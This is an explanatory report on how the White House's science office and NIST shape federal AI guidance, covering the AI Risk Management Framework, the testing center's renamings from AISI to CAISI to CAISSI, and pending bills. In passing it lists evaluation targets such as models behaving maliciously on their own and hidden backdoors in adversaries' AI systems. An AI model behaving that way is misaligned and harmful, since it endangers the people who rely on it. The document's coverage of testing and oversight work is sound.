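# The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and NIST's Work on AI: The Risk Management Framework, the AI Safety Institute and Its Successors

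## OSTP, NIST and the government's AI testing center

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House office that advises the president on science and coordinates federal agencies' work on it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, writes the federal government's AI guidance. This includes the AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Since 2023 NIST has also housed a center that tests advanced AI models, some of them before release. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in fall 2026.

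People disagree about how closely the White House should direct this work, and the question is harder partly because "the White House" includes much more than OSTP. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy, are both separate from OSTP. Presidents can also add new bodies. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

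### What each body can and cannot do

Congress created OSTP in 1976. The president appoints its director with the Senate's consent, and the director answers to the president. Under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* and the next section, the director's "primary function" is to give advice within the Executive Office of the President. The director also evaluates the federal research effort, helps OMB review every agency's research budget, and assists the president in coordinating research programs. None of these duties allows the director to hire, fire or instruct another agency's staff. The president may assign the director "other functions", which leaves some room, but the director would then be using the president's authority.

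Presidents usually give the OSTP director a second title, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, which is a White House staff rank that needs no Senate vote. Executive orders often use this title without mentioning OSTP. In January 2025 Trump ordered an AI action plan within 180 days and named the Assistant first among the officials responsible, ahead of the special advisor for AI and crypto and the national security adviser, as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. OSTP then led the writing of the plan, according to the House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* lists the long-standing question of the director's rank among the issues for Congress and notes that some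 scientists want the director in the Cabinet.

NIST's director answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the president, and OSTP is not in that chain of command. The U.S. Code gives NIST's functions to the Secretary "acting through the Director". Until 2007 the Secretary could also act through other officials where appropriate, but Congress removed that option. In 2017 Congress added that the Secretary, again acting through NIST's director, may serve as the president's principal adviser on standards policy that bears on technological competitiveness. That role overlaps with OSTP's general brief to advise on technology.

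NIST has no power to regulate. Under the definition NIST uses, a technical standard is a document that a recognized body approves by consensus and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. In the United States, private organizations write most standards, with federal agencies contributing expertise. A standard becomes binding only when someone else makes it so, for example when a regulator cites it in a rule or an agency puts it in a contract. In the U.S. Code, Congress likewise told NIST to develop an AI risk framework that is voluntary and does not require the use of specific technology products or services. Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, made a similar promise about AI models in May 2025, saying "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

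When companies give NIST information for its work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, no federal, state, tribal or local agency may use that information to regulate them. Congress put no matching clause in the section of law on NIST's AI work. A developer that shares a model with the center would therefore have to get any such assurance from its agreement with the center or from other law.

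### How White House wishes reach NIST

OSTP cannot simply give NIST orders, so it and the rest of the White House influence the agency in other ways. These differ a good deal in who has to act and how long the result lasts.

**Statute** is the slowest route and the most durable. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, Congress gave OSTP a formal coordinating role. The U.S. Code's *Coordination by Interagency Committee* requires OSTP's director to set up an interagency committee on AI and co-chair it with a representative of the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation or the Energy Department, rotating yearly. The committee writes a strategic plan and updates it at least every three years. The director also sets up an office to support the National AI Initiative, whose activities include coordinating agencies' "standards engagement". Under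 the Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, however, the Commerce Secretary appoints the outside experts on the national AI advisory committee after consulting OSTP's director and several others.

Undoing any of this takes another act of Congress, unless it expires first. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, the Initiative ends on January 1, 2031. The AI duties that Congress gave NIST in the same act are in NIST's own statute and have no end date, although Congress authorized money for them only through fiscal year 2025 ($93.7 million in that last year). That section does not mention the testing center, which the Biden administration set up and Lutnick later restructured, both by executive action.

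An **executive order** needs the president's signature. It usually directs the Secretary of Commerce to act "through" the director of NIST, which follows the chain of command in the statute. A president can revoke an order alone and immediately. NIST's page *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists Biden's October 2023 AI order as "Rescinded 1/20/2025", the day Trump returned to office. Three days later Trump ordered a review of actions that agencies had taken under it, so the reversal could affect finished work as well as future tasks.

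Executive orders are also weaker than they look from outside government. The closing section of the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), Trump's first-term order on AI, leaves agencies' legal authority unchanged, makes everything subject to available funds, and creates no right enforceable in court. If NIST had missed its deadline under that order, no company could have used the order to sue. The AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 list of tasks for agencies, is weaker still because it consists of recommendations. It has more than 90, and more than 25 of them name NIST directly, according to slides from NIST (2026).

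**Interagency committees.** OSTP works through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a White House body that brings agencies together on research policy. Members have to agree on an action, and their agencies then have to carry it out. The law lets the AI committee coordinate and plan but gives it no power to command NIST. Congress required the committee, so its subcommittees and posts are easier to change than the committee itself. NIST also has people in these groups, so it can influence OSTP as well as be influenced by it.

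**Budget requests.** Each year, OSTP and OMB send agencies a memorandum of research priorities, the agencies draft their budgets, the president sends a request to Congress, and Congress decides. The interagency committee also proposes a coordinated AI budget to OMB. Trump's 2019 order required agencies that perform or fund AI research to tell the heads of OMB and OSTP every year how they would prioritize AI and then, within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, which programs the money would go to. Congress can decline the president's proposals. According to the Congressional Research Service, it did so when President Obama's budget for fiscal year 2014 proposed reorganizing federal science education programs.

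The president nominates the Commerce Secretary and the directors of NIST and OSTP, and the Senate confirms them. The president can dismiss them alone, but the Senate must confirm any permanent successor. The leaders of the testing center don't need Senate confirmation. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, announced the AI Safety Institute's leadership in February 2024, and a later Secretary could change it without congressional approval.

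**Direct requests to staff** need no document. A White House official asks, and someone at NIST agrees or finds it hard to refuse. Such a request has no legal force of its own, and either side can drop it the next day, but it leaves the least for Congress or the public to inspect. In a mild case, NIST and OSTP together arranged online roundtables in early 2026 on barriers to AI adoption in health care, finance and education. A much stronger case is the plan for three CAISSI officials to report to OSTP's director and the National Cyber Director, which Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed from the news site The Information. Even in that case, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly first invited both men to help manage the center.

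### The 2019 order and NIST's standards plan

The order of February 11, 2019 shows one of these routes from start to finish. Michael Kratsios, who has directed OSTP since the Senate confirmed him in March 2025, was then a senior official there. He also served as US Chief Technology Officer during Trump's first term.

Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director, 180 days to issue a plan for federal engagement in AI standards. The plan had to identify the government's priority needs, the standards organizations that agencies should join, and the opportunities and obstacles for American leadership. NIST was to consult the NSTC's Select Committee on AI "as needed", along with companies, academics and non-governmental groups. The order's paragraph on the plan does not name OSTP, which had influence through the Select Committee and, elsewhere in the order, through the budget.

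NIST held a workshop on May 30 that drew more than 200 people and released a draft in early July. More than 40 organizations commented on it, according to the agency's news release. The finished plan reached the White House on August 10, 180 days after the order. In its FAQ on the assignment, NIST said it was chosen for its technical expertise, its experience with standards and its reputation as an "unbiased" convener.

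NIST's plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), identified nine areas for standards work, including safety, risk management, performance testing and trustworthiness. It described four levels of involvement for agencies (monitoring, participating, influencing and leading) and gave advice on choosing among them. NIST warned that a standard set too early can freeze a technology before anyone understands it, while one set too late may arrive after the market has committed to something else. It reported broad agreement that AI standards must take societal and ethical issues into account, but doubted whether the science was yet good enough to write such provisions. Trump's order had set the plan's subject, deadline and headings, but these judgments were NIST's own.

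In the plan, which it wrote on the president's instruction, NIST also recommended that an NSTC subcommittee at the White House name a standards coordinator for the whole government. According to NIST's *A Report to Congress*, the subcommittee chose Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

The practical effect was modest at first. The coordinator surveyed agencies and found that their direct participation in AI standards work was minimal. Some wanted to do more but lacked the resources, and they consistently said that robust participation needed senior leadership. A coordinator at NIST could collect and share information but could not make another department assign people to the work. House appropriators praised the plan and required a progress report. In the 2021 law, Congress wrote AI standards work into NIST's mission, so that work no longer depended on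 Trump's order.

### The center's place in NIST

The testing center has no comparable basis in NIST's AI statute, but it has remained within NIST. AISI was part of NIST when Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name. The following month, in June, Lutnick announced a different name, CAISI, which dropped "Safety". In slides from that month, NIST (2025) attributed the reform to Lutnick "under the direction of President Trump" and said that CAISI would continue to operate within NIST.

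The center's latest name comes from Trump's decision in late September 2026 to officially rename AI "Super Intelligence", as reported in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The State Department then applied the term to its emails, speeches, websites and official titles but preserved legal language, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). A president can rename a center this way, but only Congress can change the wording of a statute.

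NIST's page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists OSTP among the bodies the center coordinates with, along with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It does not present OSTP as the center's superior. The June 2025 announcement of CAISI had the same list.

| Name | In use | Place in NIST | President |
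|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute (AISI) | November 2023 to June 2025 | Inside NIST | Joe Biden; Donald Trump from January 20, 2025 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to fall 2026 | Inside NIST, beside the Information Technology Laboratory | Donald Trump |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since fall 2026 | Inside NIST | Donald Trump |

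## The case for keeping NIST's AI work at a distance from the White House

NIST cannot make anyone follow its AI guidance, so the guidance is only useful if people trust it. A company that adopts a voluntary framework has to write procedures and train staff, and it has less reason to do so if the text may change after the next election. Foreign governments may also suspect that American guidance reflects American politics. To address both concerns, people who want to keep NIST at a distance from the White House would have Congress set the task and NIST do the work in public, with the result staying in place when the presidency changes hands. A new president does not alter NIST's reference materials or time services, and they argue that the same should be true of its AI guidance.

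Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, used part of this argument against Biden's OSTP in January 2023. They praised NIST's public drafts and workshops as "the kind of process necessary to develop practical, technical guidance", according to FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar* similarly objected that OSTP's process "Was Not Stakeholder Driven". In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the point about permanence, writing that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

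### How NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework

The main example for this view is the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress ordered in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST asked the public for information in July 2021, held a workshop that October and published a concept paper in December. In 2022 it published a first draft for a workshop in March and a second draft for another in October. It released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, according to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021). More than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, and NIST put their feedback online, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page at NIST's AI resource center.

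NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) describes a trustworthy AI system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Organizations work toward this through four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that reads patients' records and warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under "govern", which applies at every stage, the hospital decides who is responsible for the software, who may switch it off and how staff should report problems. Under "map", it works out where the software will run and what could go wrong. A missed case can kill a patient, and too many false alarms can lead to unnecessary antibiotics and nurses ignoring the warnings. Under "measure", the hospital might run the software on its own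 past records, count both kinds of error, and check whether the rates differ by age, sex or race. Under "manage", it uses the results to decide whether to install the software, adjust it, require a nurse to confirm each warning, or reject it. If it installs the software, it keeps checking it, because the patients and treatments will change.

The framework is meant for every sector, so it sets no maximum number of missed sepsis cases, and the hospital has to choose one. This flexibility makes the framework easy to adopt but makes it hard for an outsider to tell how seriously an organization has applied it.

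NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists tables, most of them from 2024 and 2025, that match the framework to guidance from Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The tables suggest that foreign bodies have some interest in the framework, but they do not show how many companies in those countries use it or whether those companies would have cared if OSTP had written it.

NIST also had help from the White House in drafting the framework. In *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson* (2023), prepared for the framework's launch, Nelson, then a senior OSTP official, described "extensive input and insight" from OSTP. Mark Latonero, a former member of NIST's framework team, was by then working at OSTP on loan, as deputy director of its National AI Initiative Office. So NIST did not keep its distance from OSTP even on the framework, the example that supporters of distance like best. This weakens the case for separation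 more than the case for open methods, since anyone could compare the public drafts with the final text and see what had changed.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022, less than four months before NIST finished the framework, OSTP published its own non-binding guidance, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated systems.

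The two documents cover much of the same material from different perspectives. In the hospital example, NIST's framework is mainly for the managers who buy and run the software, while OSTP's Blueprint is about the patient, who should know that the hospital uses the software and be able to reach a person if it makes a mistake. Nelson called the two "complementary frameworks" and said that NIST had been "at the table" when OSTP wrote the Blueprint.

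Lucas and Comer disagreed. Their letter to OSTP director Arati Prabhakar was dated January 19, 2023, a week before the framework's release, according to ExecutiveGov. They wrote that OSTP was sending "conflicting messages about U.S. federal AI policy" and asked for a response by January 31, according to OK Energy Today's *Rep. Lucas charges White House with ignoring congressional AI standards* (2023). They also asked whether OSTP had coordinated with NIST and other agencies.

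A committee spokesperson told FedScoop that the main concern was definitions. NIST defined an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives. OSTP covered any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes or help people make decisions, among other things. A fixed formula that a benefits office uses to rank applicants clearly meets OSTP's definition, but whether it meets NIST's is debatable. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services also saw inconsistencies but doubted they mattered much in non-binding documents. She thought definitions would matter far more once they created legal requirements or liability.

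Prabhakar replied, "These documents are not contradictory," according to FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. She explained that the Blueprint does not define AI, because it covers the broader category of automated systems. She added that both documents call for protecting intellectual property when outsiders get access to a system to evaluate it. Lucas was not persuaded, and told FedScoop that "any discrepancies" between NIST's guidance and other White House documents could confuse industry.

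Prabhakar was right that documents with different scopes need not contradict each other, but the benefits office would still have had to work out which one applied to its formula. The chairmen had a stronger argument about process. OSTP had held listening sessions and issued a formal request for information, but the chairmen complained that these efforts did not match NIST's workshops and multiple public drafts. Outsiders therefore had less chance to correct the Blueprint before it came out.

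NIST had published its own table, a draft *Crosswalk* for comment, on the day it released the framework. The table matches NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI to terms in the Blueprint, pairing fairness with "algorithmic discrimination protections", for example, and explainability with "notice and explanation". It omits the Blueprint's principle on human alternatives. The Blueprint has one of the four columns, alongside the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's AI recommendation, the EU's proposed AI Act and an earlier executive order on federal agencies' use of AI. The table is useful for translating vocabulary, but companies could not use it to check that they had followed both documents.

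The Blueprint's White House origin doesn't seem to have made European officials distrust it. The December 2022 joint roadmap of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC, 2022) names both NIST's framework and OSTP's Blueprint as American work to consider when defining shared terms. This is one diplomatic document, and the Biden administration co-wrote it, but it is evidence against the idea that foreign governments will only work with guidance that Congress ordered.

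### The instruction to revise the framework

Biden's OSTP published a second document and left NIST's text alone. The Trump administration went further in the OSTP-led AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that the Commerce Department, through NIST, revise the framework to eliminate "references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (quoted from the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan listed topics for NIST to delete, whereas Congress had given it a subject to work on.

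It is unclear how much NIST would have to remove. The framework's summary warns of "inequitable" outcomes for communities and lists sustainability among the core concepts of responsible AI. NIST could read the instruction narrowly, cut a few phrases and leave the sepsis example unchanged. If it also dropped fairness as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, the hospital would lose an explicit reason to check whether the software misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital could still run that check, since the framework is voluntary either way.

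By early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan, NIST had not released a revised framework, so the plan's instruction had not yet changed the text of version 1.0. NIST posted a notice that a revised version "is in progress," citing the instruction. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page on its main website. A profile applies the framework to a particular sector or technology, as NIST did for generative AI in July 2024, and is separate from the revision.

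The reason for the wait is not public. The original framework took 18 months, so a careful revision could take as long, but the White House may also have stopped pressing for it. Meanwhile, companies know that NIST intends to change the framework but not how. Those who want NIST kept at a distance from the White House worry about this kind of uncertainty. Some new work on the framework has continued despite it. In August 2025, three weeks after the plan came out, the American standards committee INCITS produced two new tables matching the framework to international standards.

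NIST adopted the White House's vocabulary much faster. By September 30, 2026, within days of Trump's decision to rename AI, the agency had titled its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, although the framework kept its old name. On November 9 it released a draft report on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems" ("SI" stands for super intelligence), according to a NIST bulletin (2026). The bulletin described a literature review, conversations with experts and a comment period until December 18, all normal for NIST. The new wording does not make the research worse, but foreign readers will now find a term chosen by an American president in a technical reference work.

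The comparison with reference materials also has a weak point. The sepsis software's error rate is a measurement, but deciding to compare it across racial groups requires a judgment about which errors matter. Nelson praised the framework for moving "from the technical to the sociotechnical", meaning that it considers how AI affects people and society. Someone who disagrees with NIST's judgments about those effects can reasonably ask why they should outlast the administration under which NIST made them. Supporters of distance can reply that they object less to the revision than to how the administration ordered it, and that a president who wants different judgments should ask NIST to reopen the text for public comment without specifying the deletions in advance.

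### Bills to put the center into law

The testing center, unlike the framework, has no basis in statute, but lawmakers have watched it closely. In December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, from both parties, wrote to NIST's director about the need for care in AISI's research funding, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. In 2024, the committee passed a bill to authorize a similar center, but it did not become law.

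Obernolte, one of the six, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 18, 2026, with Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, among the original cosponsors. The bill would write the center's existence and duties into law so that an executive order could not undo them. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would amend the National AI Initiative Act and give the center the purpose of keeping the United States ahead in AI research, development and evaluation. The committee approved the bill 29–0 a week after its introduction, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists that vote as the latest action.

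The bill would authorize $20 million for the center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members wanted more, but a House rule kept them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, the Science Committee's Republican chairman, said that funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". An authorization only permits spending, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

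The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on June 4, is much more ambitious. It would authorize $100 million per fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The center would write voluntary guidelines, develop standards for AI security, evaluate AI systems and monitor AI progress, as Michele Hujber wrote for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. It would also license independent organizations to audit large AI developers, and the auditors would report to the center. The developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

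The draft also contains limits on state AI laws, which drew objections from Democrats, labor groups and AI safety advocates, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By July the sponsors had not formally introduced it, and Transformer judged that the dispute had "all but killed" its chances in this Congress. The sponsors have been trying to pass parts of it as separate bills. In the Senate, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Todd Young have renewed a bill on AI standards that includes a testbed program and a prize competition, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. Any of these measures not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

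The two House proposals differ on where to put the center. The AI Security and Innovation Act would leave it in NIST for now and require a study of moving it elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The draft Great American AI Act would move it out of NIST but keep it within the department. The draft would give the center more prominence and a licensing power, but NIST's director would no longer stand between the center and the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's Cabinet. Companies that share models with the center partly because NIST is not a regulator might become more careful about what they share. The draft could therefore be the worse proposal for someone who wants distance from the White House, even though it provides more funding.

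Writing the center into law would make it hard for a president to abolish, and the added stability might help it recruit. But it would not by itself protect the person in charge. Transformer reported that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he began leading CAISI. It did not identify the office responsible. A president could do the same again unless the law limited the grounds for dismissal. Officials could also keep the center's evaluations private, as the administration did when it stopped CAISI's reports in June, unless Congress required their publication. A statutory mandate would not keep the White House out of the center's technical work either. NIST already had such a mandate for the AI Risk Management Framework when the administration told it which topics to remove.

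## The case for White House direction, and the mandates it produced

Two administrations have created the testing center and renamed it twice, while Congress has failed to pass a bill on it. People who favor White House direction see this speed as its main practical advantage. They also argue that White House direction is more democratic, because NIST's guidance involves value judgments and voters can remove a president but not a NIST scientist.

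Another argument for White House direction is that AI policy requires coordination between departments. John Hamre, president of the think tank CSIS, made this case when he introduced OSTP director Michael Kratsios in July 2025. Each federal department has its own subject, he said, but AI "just cuts across everything", so the president's office has to design the policy (*Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). His colleague Gregory Allen gave an example from outside NIST. The AI Action Plan has intelligence agencies help enforce export controls on AI chips, which Allen thought no department could have arranged alone.

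Kratsios offered a smaller example at a House hearing on January 14, 2026. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), he said that a farmer's drone concerns the aviation regulator, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Agriculture, and that OSTP can bring all three together. At the same hearing, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, counted at least six competing standards for how AI agents communicate and urged Kratsios to have NIST convene the companies behind them. Foster offered legislation but guessed that the White House could act without it. Kratsios replied that his team had just been discussing the idea. The following month, CAISI announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, although NIST was already working on agent security and may not have needed prompting.

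The hearing gave less support to the argument about accountability. When Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked why NIST had lost more than 400 employees, Kratsios said he was not familiar with the firings and did not want to speak for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He also referred questions about NIST's manufacturing programs to Commerce. Deferring to Commerce was correct under the chain of command, but it means that the official who coordinates the plan cannot fully answer for the agency that carries out much of it, so Congress has to question Lutnick as well.

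### Kratsios's view of NIST

Kratsios did not mention NIST or the center in his written statement to the House Science Committee for that hearing, but he gave his views on them under questioning. He wanted NIST to concentrate on metrology, the science of measurement. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) quotes him as saying that "political rhetoric" in NIST's work "devalues and corrupts" the rest. He presented the instruction to revise the AI Risk Management Framework as a way to take politics out of NIST, though his critics would answer that a White House list of topics to delete is also political.

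He had been more specific the previous July. The day after the Action Plan came out, he said in GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief* that NIST should go "back to basics" so that everyone is "talking the same language" about how to evaluate a model. At CSIS a few days later, he described how a biologist tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it dangerous questions. This gives some answer, but it is slow, and two biologists may ask different questions and reach different conclusions. If NIST worked out a reliable method, a bank could use the same science to check that a model does not leak customers' data.

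GovCIO Media summarized Kratsios's position as being that industry would then create the standards for examining AI. But he also said that NIST exists to "promulgate best-in-class standards". The two statements are compatible in practice, because NIST supplies much of the measurement behind the standards that private organizations write.

His view of the center's priorities is harder to reconcile with its work. In January he complained of an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a few frontier models (the most capable ones). He expected most companies to use smaller models adapted to finance, health or farming, and thought NIST could do the most good by helping them test those. Yet the Action Plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (McKenzie, 2026) describes the plan as co-authored by Kratsios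 and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto. The government has focused more on frontier models since he spoke, with new testing agreements in May 2026 and then Executive Order 14409.

Kratsios told another House hearing, in July 2026, that the center would benefit from more resources. Obernolte, who sponsors the bill to codify it, put the need at close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). But the administration had proposed cutting NIST's overall budget by 28% for fiscal year 2026, and McKenzie reported in January that Congress was on course to keep funding roughly level. When Obernolte asked Kratsios in January whether Congress should codify the center, he praised its work but did not say yes, according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*.

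### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidance on developing AI safely. The guidance was to include a generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework and guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Biden also invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry, to make companies report on their most powerful models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The reports had to include the results of the companies' red-team tests.

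The Commerce Department announced an AI safety institute on November 1, two days after the order, which had not mentioned one. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in Britain at the time for an international summit on AI safety. The department said the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks. OSTP had no formal role in running the institute.

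OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give AISI access to their models before and after release. That November, just over a year after the presidential order that began this work, AISI and the UK institute published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held up.

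In a national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, Biden made AISI the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. Within 180 days, AISI was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. It was to check whether models could help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The Energy Department took the lead on nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency on classified cyber testing. This is the kind of division of labor Hamre had in mind, because NIST could not have assigned tasks to either agency.

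Kratsios described this period differently at CSIS. He said that fear had driven almost all of the Biden administration's AI policy and that the order had set "weird, arbitrary limits" around pre-deployment testing. He also said nobody could define the "safety" in the institute's name, which meant diversity issues to some people and weapons to others. The computing threshold was somewhat arbitrary, as any such number would be, but it determined which companies had to report and did not limit what they could build or release. The word "safety" was also vague, and Biden's order had a long section on equity and civil rights. But the tests AISI published were mostly about hacking, biology and software, so his criticism applies more to the politics around the institute than to its testing.

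### Trump's order, the Action Plan and two new names

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty. He left the 2024 memorandum in place that day but told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda. Three days later he ordered the AI Action Plan. The order required its three lead officials, among them his science adviser, to coordinate with the White House economic and domestic policy advisers and the budget director. The only other officials they had to include were the department heads whom the science and national security advisers considered relevant, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The Commerce Secretary therefore had no guaranteed say in a plan that would give his department much of the work. OSTP did ask for public comments, and Kratsios reported 10,000 responses.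 But unlike NIST with its framework, OSTP did not publish drafts for people to correct.

Lutnick announced the change from AISI to CAISI on June 3, 2025, seven weeks before the plan came out, and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The plan then confirmed that the center would continue, which had been in doubt. Allen told Kratsios that he had heard opinions in Washington ranging from "the most important agency in the world" to calls to get rid of it "yesterday".

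Besides the frontier evaluations, the plan gave the center several jobs:

- examine Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points and for censorship
- look for security weaknesses, such as hidden backdoors, in adversaries' AI systems used in critical infrastructure
- help federal agencies evaluate AI for their own purposes, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share methods
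- work with industry so that organizations' plans for responding to cyber incidents also cover AI

CAISI quickly began work on Chinese models and published an evaluation of DeepSeek's at the end of September 2025. Obernolte praised the evaluation at the January hearing.

Trump himself ordered the latest change of name. On September 29, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had already polled his Truth Social followers, and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The order mentions no other consultation.

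For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning that the 2020 law gives AI. An ordinary spam filter could therefore count as super intelligence, a term researchers usually reserve for systems far more capable than people. The law firm Wiley warned in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that federal terms could come to differ from those used in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs.

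Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of SI, including possible changes to the definition of AI in the statute. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, but the order requires him only to submit the language, not to publish it, so he may have met the deadline privately.

### What changed besides the names

| | AISI | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
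| Stated purpose | Support standards and testing for safe, secure AI; from October 2024, main government contact for voluntary testing | Industry's main government contact for testing and for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI | The same, for "SI" |
| Risks tested | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behavior, automated development of dangerous models | "Demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | The same |
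| Foreign models | No specific task | Assess adversaries' models, their adoption abroad, backdoors and foreign influence | The same |
| International role | Work with other countries' safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology | The same |
| Standards | Help develop standards for safety, security, testing and labeling AI-generated content | Help industry write voluntary standards; ensure US "dominance" of international ones | The same |

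The 2026 renaming changed little except the wording. The task list on NIST's CAISSI page is nearly identical to the one Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" substituted for "AI".

The 2025 renaming is harder to classify because much of the daily work carried over. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from that March, describes automated tests of models' general reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, along with evaluations of their cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Most of this resembles AISI's work in 2024. The center's role as the main contact for industry also comes almost directly from Biden's memorandum, though the Trump administration did not draw attention to the connection.

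Other changes went beyond vocabulary. The assessments of foreign models are new work that takes staff time, and the center has continued them under both of its later names. The international role nearly reversed. In November 2024 AISI hosted the first meeting of a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco, whereas its successors have instructions to resist foreign rules that Washington considers unnecessary. Kratsios told the January hearing that "we have directed NIST" to give priority to international standards that reflect American values, which he linked to selling American AI abroad. (He did not say who "we" were, and OSTP itself cannot direct NIST.)

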